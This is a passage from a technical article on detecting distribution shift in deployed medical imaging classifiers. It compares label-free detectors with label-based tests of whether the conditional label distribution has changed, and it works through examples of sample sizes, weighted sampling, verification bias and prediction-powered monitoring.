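3. Do the same with 100 batches of unseen development images to find the normal rate of disagreement.
4. Raise an alarm if the rate for the new images is higher than in 95% of those batches.

Classifying a single training image correctly counts for more than disagreeing with the deployed classifier on the entire new batch. If the new images resemble the training images, a classifier can hardly disagree with the deployed one without also getting some training images wrong. If the new images are unfamiliar, it can disagree much more.

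With just 10 pathology images from a shifted source, the Detectron detected the shift 97% of the time, compared with 42% for the next-best method and 16% for a test on the classifier's scores. With 50 images, the score test reached 87%. However, each Detectron test requires training several networks, which takes far more computing than comparing scores.

A high rate of disagreement shows that other answers would fit the training data equally well, but the deployed classifier may still be right. All three datasets in the main experiments involved shifts that lowered performance, so the detection rates do not show how often the Detectron would flag a harmless shift.

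The method assumes that P(Y|X) stays the same, so it would miss the radiologists' new criteria. Ginsberg and colleagues also warn that it can miss harmful covariate shifts if the family of models is unsuitable. For example, a very simple family may contain no classifier that both fits the old images and disagrees on the new ones. Training for too long is also a problem, because the classifiers eventually learn to disagree on nearly every image in both sets.

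### Predicting the classifier's errors

A second model can also learn to predict a classifier's errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test tracks a classifier's errors over time but needs labels. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the true errors in this test with predicted ones.

The method can work even if the error predictor is wrong about some images. Suppose the predictor marks 100 of 1,000 labelled development images as likely errors, and 85 of them are errors. In production, it marks 160 per 1,000. If no more than 15 of these were correctly classified, the classifier makes at least 145 errors per 1,000 of the kind the predictor can detect, up from 85. The method raises an alarm when the rise in marked images is too large to be due to chance.

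The guarantee against false alarms holds only if correct results wrongly marked as errors do not become more common. The predictor can also miss a real drop in performance. If both networks mistook the new lung disease from the earlier example for healthy tissue, the estimated error rate would stay level.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method mostly on tabular data. It detected 83% of harmful artificial shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. They then trained a separate income-prediction model for each US state on 2014 data, and applied each model to other states and years. There, the method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, but 2% of its alarms were false. They counted any rise in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been trivial. Their main image test used photographs of faces, so the method's performance on medical images is unknown.

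### Agreement on brain haemorrhages

Some commercial classifiers give hospitals only a yes or no, without a score. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes a way to monitor such a product. The researchers trained five networks to detect bleeding in the brain, using 18,370 labelled CT examinations from a public collection. They then compared the networks' answers with those of an FDA-cleared detector on 2,919 examinations from their own hospital.

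| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one network disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The detector was right in 91% of the cases where all five networks agreed with it, and in 65% of the others. Agreement is therefore informative, but the networks also all agreed with the detector on nearly a quarter of its errors. In 117 of the 138 cases that all six systems got wrong, they missed a haemorrhage. Most of these cases involved a very subtle haemorrhage or something that closely resembled one. The researchers warn that unanimous agreement could give doctors false confidence in such cases.

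Agreement is also less useful when haemorrhages are rare. The researchers simulated sending a case back to a radiologist if the detector found no haemorrhage and all five networks disagreed. They assumed the radiologist would always be right. At a prevalence of 30%, this raised accuracy by 3.4% relative to the detector alone, and 1.1% of cases went back unnecessarily. At 5%, accuracy rose by only 0.4%, and 1.4% of cases went back unnecessarily.

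The researchers suggest tracking agreement over weeks or months to detect drift, but did not test this. If a new scanner caused all six systems to make the same errors, agreement would stay high while performance fell. A hospital would also need a large labelled collection for every finding it wanted to monitor, because the benefit of more training data levelled off only after about 10,000 examinations.

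### Simulating a new scanner

Stammel and colleagues' generative model, which imitates a change of scanner, also makes it possible to estimate performance without new labels, because the altered images keep their original ones. They call this counterfactual stress testing. The model encodes an X-ray as a set of numbers, switches the recorded scanner type, and rebuilds the image from the same numbers. This is meant to change the image's appearance while leaving the patient's anatomy largely intact.

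The correlation of 0.93 with real changes on chest X-rays, compared with 0.30 for sharpening, comes from only 18 results. Nine are for classifiers moved to Philips images, where performance generally fell, and nine are for classifiers moved to IDC images, where it generally rose. Much of the correlation may therefore come from the difference between the two manufacturers.

The study's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the changes, supports this reading. It was 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match. If all nine classifiers got worse on Philips images and all nine improved on IDC images, a method that predicted only these directions and otherwise ordered the classifiers at random would average about 0.53. The simulation therefore predicted the direction of each scanner's effect well, but the pooled figures are weak evidence that it could predict which classifier's performance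 would drop most.

The simulation also predicted the size of the loss on Philips images fairly well. Stammel and colleagues measured performance by average precision, which summarises, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a classifier ranks positive cases above the others. The simulation's average error was 0.017, compared with 0.041 for the best simple alteration. It predicted the improvement on IDC images no better than blurring the old X-rays did, with errors of 0.032 and 0.031 respectively.

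The results for mammograms were weaker. The classifiers graded breast density, and the researchers simulated a move from one type of machine to three others. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 96% of cases, but the correlation was only 0.69. The simulation underestimated the losses, particularly on the Senographe 2000D, where its average error in AUC was 0.031, compared with 0.033 for the best simple alteration.

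The real test images had the same mix of diagnoses or density grades as the originals, so these comparisons do not test what happens when prevalence also changes. The simulation also cannot show the effect of new diagnostic criteria, because every altered image keeps its old label.

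## Checking that the conditional label distribution is stable

Most of the label-free estimates assume that P(Y|X), the probability of a finding given the image, is stable. A hospital cannot test this assumption with unlabelled images, however many it collects. It has to have experts label a carefully chosen sample of production images.

### Two hospitals with identical images

Two hypothetical hospitals, A and B, receive X-rays from the same distribution P(X) and use the same frozen classifier. Out of every 1,000 X-rays, 100 show a certain haze, and the classifier flags all 100. At hospital A, 80 of those 100 patients have pneumonia, the same proportion as in development. At hospital B, only 30 do, so the classifier produces 70 false positives instead of 20.

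A monitor without labels receives only the images, their headers and the classifier's scores. The scores depend only on the images, so everything the monitor receives has the same distribution at both hospitals. Its alarms must then be equally likely too:

P(alarm at A) = P(alarm at B)

Nothing has changed at hospital A, so the left side is the false-alarm rate. If that is 5%, the monitor also has only a 5% chance of raising an alarm at hospital B, where the classifier is doing much worse. The argument doesn't depend on how the monitor works, so it applies to autoencoders, MMD, score tests and future methods. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a test of this on non-medical data. When only P(Y|X) changed, all of its label-free measures stayed exactly the same in every monitoring window.

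Neither an alarm nor its absence shows whether P(Y|X) has changed. If both hospitals start to take more bedside X-rays, the alarm is again equally likely at each. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that a monitor without labels can detect a shift in which P(X) and P(Y|X) change together, but it still tests only P(X).

To learn more from the images, a hospital has to assume that something else is fixed. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) gives assumptions of this kind for tests that combine labelled and unlabelled cases. For example, if P(X|Y) is fixed, a change in P(X) must come from a change in prevalence. The hospital cannot confirm from the images that P(X|Y) is fixed, so relying on it replaces one untested assumption with another.

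### What RapidRead's steady errors could show

Fitzke and colleagues concluded from images alone that P(X) and P(Y|X) "exhibit almost no change", because their autoencoder's weekly reconstruction errors hardly changed after release. They therefore expected performance to stay close to the test results.

The reconstruction errors in the RapidRead paper do not show that P(Y|X) was stable, though it may well have been. The errors would have been exactly the same if every veterinary radiologist had adopted new criteria for an enlarged heart. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) point out more generally in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* that autoencoders capture changes in P(X) but cannot track P(Y|X) when labels are delayed. The RapidRead paper's definition of the shift under study also included the stability of P(Y|X), so the paper reported an assumption as a finding.

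If P(X|Y) were fixed, steady images would suggest steady prevalence, and so a steady P(Y|X). But RapidRead's labels are radiologists' judgements of the images, so the image causes the label. Castro and colleagues argue that in such cases P(X) carries no information about P(Y|X), because the supply of images and the habits of the people who label them are separate mechanisms.

The labelling method changed in 2020. Before then, a program extracted findings from the report on the whole study and applied them to every image that showed the relevant body part. From 2020, a radiologist labelled each image individually. If a nodule was visible in only one of three chest views, the old method would label all three as positive, while the new one could label just one. The autoencoder learned from the archived images and then processed later ones, so the labelling changed at about the point where monitoring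 began.

Fitzke and colleagues had labels that could have revealed a change in performance, but their paper gives only one figure per finding for the whole period. They tested RapidRead on 9,311 studies from routine use, 915 of which showed an enlarged heart, and found a sensitivity of 92% for that finding. Comparing the first half of those 915 cases with the second would usually have revealed a change in sensitivity of five percentage points. Pneumothorax had only 44 cases, so a change would have had to be about 37 points to be as easy to detect.

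### Causes that preserve P(Y|X)

Without labels, a hospital can still consider whether the cause of a change would be expected to leave P(Y|X) the same. Castro and colleagues distinguish five types of shift, and the last column of the table applies their analysis to the risk of the finding for a given image.

| Shift | What changes | Example | Risk for a given image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients' anatomy | Older patients | Stays the same if the image shows everything relevant |
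| Annotation | How people label an image | A new grading policy | Changes |
| Prevalence | How common the disease is | An epidemic | Changes, but Bayes' rule can correct it |
| Manifestation | How the disease affects the body | A virus variant that causes milder lung damage | Usually changes, with no general correction |
| Acquisition | How anatomy becomes pixels | A new scanner | May change |

Population and annotation shift apply to labels that people derive from the image. Prevalence and manifestation shift apply when the disease affects what the image shows and the label records the disease itself, as a laboratory result does.

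The same epidemic can therefore change P(Y|X) for one label and leave it unchanged for another. Suppose a hazy pattern is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without, a likelihood ratio of 9. At a prevalence of 10%, the odds of pneumonia are 1:9 before the X-ray and 9:9 after it shows haze, so the risk is 50%. When prevalence falls to 2%, the odds go from 1:49 to 9:49, and the risk is about 16%. P(Y|X) for that X-ray has then fallen by about two-thirds if the label comes from a laboratory test, but it can stay the same if the label is "the radiologist reports haze", because the X-ray looks the same.

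Real sites can differ far more than this. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that 36 of 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, as were 27 of 103 from Emory University and 447 of 449 in a collection from the company iCAD. A feature with a likelihood ratio of 9 would mean an 89% risk of cancer at Duke, 76% at Emory and over 99.9% in the iCAD collection. The paper describes all five of Castro and colleagues' shifts as relevant to these sites, so prevalence is unlikely to be the only difference.

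### The same pixels with a different meaning

A software update that sharpens chest X-rays can change P(Y|X) on its own, as the brightening update did in the earlier example. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have scarred lungs. With the old software, a network of fine lines is visible in 60 of them and in 20 of the other 900, so three in four patients with visible lines have scarring. With the new software, the lines are visible in 80 patients with scarring and 240 without, so only one in four patients with visible lines has scarring.

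Image quality can also be a misleading predictor. Castro and colleagues describe a prostate cancer classifier developed on high-resolution MRI scans of mostly younger men, then used in hospitals with ordinary scanners and older patients. They warn that a model may learn to treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk. If sharp scans once came mainly from younger men, they will indicate a different level of risk when a hospital starts using the better scanner for everyone.

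A dog's breed raises a similar problem if the X-ray does not reveal it. Suppose two breeds look alike on a chest X-ray, but among dogs with a certain heart size, 60% of one breed and 10% of the other have disease. If the first breed makes up 90% of the dogs with such an image, the risk is 55%. If its share falls to 50%, the risk falls to 35%, although the risk within each breed is unchanged. For a classifier that receives only the pixels, P(Y|X) has changed. If the breed were visible on the X-ray, each breed's images would have their own stable risk, and the same change in the mix of breeds would be a pure covariate shift.

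Adding the breed to the classifier's inputs would therefore remove this change in P(Y|X), but retraining on more X-rays without the breed would not. The sharpened images need a different fix, because the update has weakened the link between visible lines and scarring for every patient.

### New criteria and new sources of labels

Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* that chest X-ray classifiers fail on new collections more because the labels differ than because the images do. They trained networks on several public collections and tested each network on the others. The networks transferred well for an enlarged heart, edema and fluid around the lung, but poorly for vaguer labels such as infiltration. The researchers would not expect covariate shift alone to preserve performance on more than half of the findings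 while performance on the rest varied so much.

Uneven changes in performance across findings are weak evidence that the conditional label distribution has shifted, because a change in the images can easily make one finding harder to detect and spare another. A coarser detector, for instance, can blur small nodules but leave the outline of the heart clear. Comparing labels for the same images gives better evidence because it holds X fixed. When other teams relabelled X-rays from ChestX-ray14, the agreement with the original pneumonia labels had an F1 score of only 10%. In one relabelling project, at least one of the three readers disagreed about airspace opacity on 10% of the images.

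In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of the label source. Two consultant radiologists labelled 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge without seeing the reports, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. The same two radiologists also labelled the reports without seeing the images. Across 12 findings, 59% of the positive labels from images were negative according to the reports, and 40% of the positive labels from reports were negative according to the images.

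For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, the kappa between reports and images was about 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Careless reading of the reports does not explain this low agreement, because the two readers of the reports had a kappa of 0.94 with each other. The senior radiologist attributed many of the disagreements to clinical history, which doctors use when writing a report but the image readers did not have.

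Changing the label source also changed the measured performance of the classifiers. The average AUC for consolidation was 0.77 with labels from images and 0.71 with labels from reports. For atelectasis, the rankings of a group of fine-tuned models under the two sources were almost unrelated. If a hospital switched from report labels to expert reading halfway through the year, its classifier's measured AUC could rise by 0.06 on the same X-rays, with no change to the classifier. In a second collection, even labels from different sections of the same reports, findings and impression, agreed poorly, with an average kappa of 0.31.

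### Testing whether the period still predicts the label

A hospital with labels from both periods can test directly whether P(Y|X) is stable. It is stable if, among images that look the same, knowing the period does not help predict the label. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) expresses this as statistical independence between label and time given the data. The same test works for two sites, with the site in place of the period.

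In the following example, experts labelled 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two years by the same criteria.

| Appearance | Last year | With pneumonia | This year | With pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lungs | 600 | 12 (2%) | 300 | 6 (2%) |
| Faint haze | 300 | 60 (20%) | 500 | 150 (30%) |
| Dense patch | 100 | 70 (70%) | 200 | 140 (70%) |

Pneumonia cases rose from 142 to 296. If the risk in each row had stayed the same, there would have been 246 cases with the new mix of images, so covariate shift accounts for about two-thirds of the rise. The other 50 cases come from the middle row, hazy X-rays, where the risk rose from 20% to 30%. If the underlying risk had not changed, a difference that large would occur by chance in about 2 of 1,000 comparisons, so the year still predicts the label for these X-rays.

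A regression can check whether P(Y|X) is stable without dividing the images into groups. It predicts the label from a set of image features, then adds the period as a predictor. If adding the period improves the prediction, P(Y|X) has probably changed, where X is that set of features. The regression should also let the effect of the period differ between kinds of image, because a rise in the probability of a label for one kind can cancel out a fall for another.

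It is hard to decide which images are comparable. This year's hazy X-rays might be hazier than last year's, in which case the rise in the middle row would come from a covariate shift that the grouping was too coarse to show. Finer groups reduce this problem but leave fewer labels in each. Dolin and colleagues consider grouping and kernel methods impractical when there are many features. A hospital can still test a few features it has reason to suspect, such as the scanner, the view and the breed, but a good result applies only to those features.

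*De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (2024) develops a more general test, building on work by Hu and Lei. It weights the old cases to match the new mix of images, then scores every case by how typical its label is of the new period, given its image. An old case should outrank a new one half the time if P(Y|X) is unchanged, and less often if it has changed. Both the weights and the scores have to come from models, which are hard to fit for images. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) notes that the guarantees of standard independence tests do not automatically carry over to this problem, because those tests treat the period as random, whereas a hospital decides in advance how many images to take from each period.

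Dolin and colleagues suggest testing for a change in prevalence first and, if there is none, comparing the joint distribution of images and labels. They acknowledge that this works as a test for concept shift only if P(X) is unchanged. A new mix of scanners, for example, would also change the joint distribution. If prevalence has changed, they suggest comparing the images separately for patients with and without the finding. A prevalence shift doesn't change the distribution of images within either group, but a covariate shift usually does, so this comparison can't separate covariate shift from concept shift either.

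If the hospital suspects that its labelling criteria have changed, it can relabel old images, which avoids the problem of comparability. Suppose radiologists relabel 200 X-rays from last year without seeing the original labels, and 30 change from negative to positive while 6 change the other way. Ordinary inconsistency should produce about as many changes in each direction, and would produce a split this uneven less than once in 10,000 times. Because the images are the same, the labelling must have changed.

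### Risk at a given score

Many hospitals would check P(Y|X) by asking whether a score still corresponds to the same risk. This tests calibration, which a pure covariate shift can disrupt, as the bedside X-rays showed. If two types of image both score 0.3 but have true risks of 0.2 and 0.4, moving from equal numbers of each to 10% of the first and 90% of the second raises the observed risk at that score from 0.30 to 0.38, even though P(Y|X) has not changed for any image.

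The calibration check can also miss a real change in P(Y|X). If the risks of the two types both moved to 0.3 while the mix stayed equal, P(Y|X) would have changed for all of these images, but the check would show nothing. The remedy is to compare periods within each type of image as well as at each score.

The rise from 0.30 to 0.38 still matters to patients, and the hospital may need to recalibrate whatever the cause. If a change in the mix of images caused it, the hospital can correct it using importance weights and the old labels, but a real change in P(Y|X) requires new labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the hospital would need about 550 labelled images with scores near 0.3 from each period.

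### How many images to label

The usual formula for the number of cases needed to estimate a proportion p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a sensitivity near 90% and a margin of five points, n is 3.84 × 0.09/0.0025, or about 139 patients with the finding. If 2% of patients have it, experts must label about 139/0.02 = 6,950 randomly chosen images to find that many, which would take 116 hours at a minute per image. The RapidRead network receives 6,950 images in half a day, but an average clinic would need more than four years to receive them.

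Estimating a specificity near 90% with the same precision takes only about 140 images, because nearly every image is negative. A small audit can therefore estimate the false-positive rate well but provides almost no information about how often the classifier misses disease.

Detecting a change in sensitivity takes more labels than estimating its current value. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, a hospital would need about 315 patients with the finding, or 15,750 random images if 2% show it, even if the 90% figure were known exactly. As in drift tests, repeated images of the same patient should count only once.

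### Sampling by score

Most randomly chosen images are obvious negatives, so a hospital can save work by labelling more of the images that are likely to matter. Suppose a classifier has scored 100,000 images, 2,000 of which show the finding, and flags those that score at least 0.5, with a sensitivity of 90%.

| Score | Images | With the finding | Labelled | Findings expected in the sample | Weight of each label |
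|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 6,000 | 1,800 | 300 | 90 | 20 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 14,000 | 180 | 1,550 | 20 | 9 |
| Under 0.1 | 80,000 | 20 | 1,250 | 0.3 | 64 |

Each labelled image's weight is the number of images it represents. Without weights, the estimated sensitivity would be about 90/110, or 82%, because the experts labelled a larger share of the middle group than of the flagged images. Weighting corrects the estimate to 90%. For a margin of five points, this plan needs 3,100 labels, less than half as many as random sampling.

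The saving depends on the lowest group containing very few findings. In this example, there is a 73% chance that the 1,250 labels in that group include no findings. Even then, there could still be about 190 missed cases among the 80,000 images, which would put sensitivity at 83%. A new disease that the classifier cannot distinguish from healthy tissue would also fall in this group. Cutting the group's labels further to save time would therefore be a mistake, and a hospital that suspects such a disease should label more.

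### Missing and late labels

Routine care supplies some free labels, but mostly for patients already suspected of having the disease. Suppose that, for the same 100,000 images, doctors verify all 6,000 flagged patients and 1,040 of the others, including 40 of the 200 whose disease the classifier missed. Sensitivity among verified patients is 1,800/1,840, or 98%, and specificity is 1,000/5,200, or 19%. The true figures are 90% and 96%. Only the share of flagged patients who have the disease, 30%, is correct. If doctors verified only the flagged patients, the classifier would appear to have a sensitivity of 100%.

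This bias can be corrected if the decision to verify depends only on the image. Castro and colleagues explain that P(Y|X) is then the same for verified and unverified patients, so comparisons within similar images remain valid. But doctors also order tests because of things the image does not show, such as a cough or a family history. Verifying a small random sample of unflagged patients is therefore safer than relying on the correction.

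Delayed labels create a similar bias. Suppose that four weeks after the examination, 80% of patients with a disease have a confirmed label, but only 20% of those without it do, because ruling a disease out takes longer. Among the labelled patients, a true risk of 20% would appear to be 50%. A hospital that compared last month's labels with last year's complete ones would see an apparent rise in risk for every kind of image. It can avoid this by waiting until the new labels are complete, or by comparing both periods using only the labels that were available four weeks after each examination. The second option is faster, but fails if the laboratory has become quicker between the two periods.

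### Tests that need fewer labels

Dolin and colleagues discuss several ways to reduce the number of labels needed. Surrogate labels, such as billing codes or laboratory results, cost little, but their relation to the disease can drift. Active labelling sends experts the images expected to be most informative. Dolin and colleagues suggest choosing images the model is uncertain about when the aim is to detect worse performance, and a diverse set when the aim is to detect a change in prevalence. The selected images do not represent the full set, so the analysis has to account for how they were chosen. Dolin and colleagues also cite query strategies for two-sample tests that keep the false-alarm rate valid.

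They propose one test for whether performance has fallen by more than the tolerance τ and another for whether it is below an absolute minimum. A classifier that started far above the minimum can fall by more than τ and still be above it.

Prediction-powered monitoring combines a few expert labels with many labels from a second model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend Podkopaev and Ramdas's test in this way. In its simplest form, the estimate is

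error rate = (error rate on unlabelled images, using the second model's labels) + (average correction from the expert-labelled images)

Suppose the classifier is wrong on 8% of 10,000 production images when judged against the second model's labels. Experts label another 200 images and find 24 errors (12%), while the second model's labels give 18 errors (9%) on the same 200. The second model's labels therefore understate the error rate by three points, and the corrected estimate is 8% + 3% = 11%. If 14 errors appear in both counts, the standard error is about 1.9 points, compared with 2.3 for the expert labels alone. Reaching 1.9 points with expert labels alone would take about 300 labeled images.

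The estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, because the expert labels measure its bias. A poor model makes the estimate less precise, but the method can use earlier data to reduce its reliance on that model. The expert-labelled images must be a random sample of the same stream. If doctors verified only flagged patients, the correction would be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on small everyday photographs, not medical images. They gradually added noise to the photographs and provided one expert label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error since the start passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for expert labels alone, and a monitor without labels raised none during the experiment. This is a small gain, about 40 labels out of 800. They also allowed a 25% chance of a false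 alarm, so a hospital that wanted 5% would wait longer for an alarm.

The method monitors the error rate rather than P(Y|X), so a covariate shift alone can trigger it. The error rate is enough to decide whether a classifier has become unsafe, but the hospital still has to compare similar images to find out why.

### Tracing a fall in performance to its cause

The working group at the UK medicines regulator treats this as a joint problem for clinicians, data scientists and regulators. Rotalinti and colleagues recommend first checking whether performance has fallen, then looking for changes in the patients or the quality of measurement, and finally reviewing how people assign the labels. They stress that a fall in performance is not enough on its own to identify concept shift.

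Reviewing the labels last seems to be the wrong order. Measured performance depends on the labels, so a new definition can create an apparent fall in performance, or conceal a real one, at the first step. The working group's examples include revised diagnostic thresholds and a new version of the international disease codes. Such changes are usually dated and documented, so checking for them takes minutes, whereas a new audit can take months.

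Several causes can also act together. Rotalinti and colleagues describe sepsis models whose warnings lead to earlier treatment, which changes the patients' condition, the tests that doctors order and the relation between the two. They consider two problems unsolved, which are determining how much of a fall in performance each cause explains and detecting changes reliably when labels are few or late. A hospital can make it easier to separate the causes by recording changes in diagnostic criteria and label sources in the same log as scanner updates, and by keeping a fixed set of old images for radiologists to relabel after each change.
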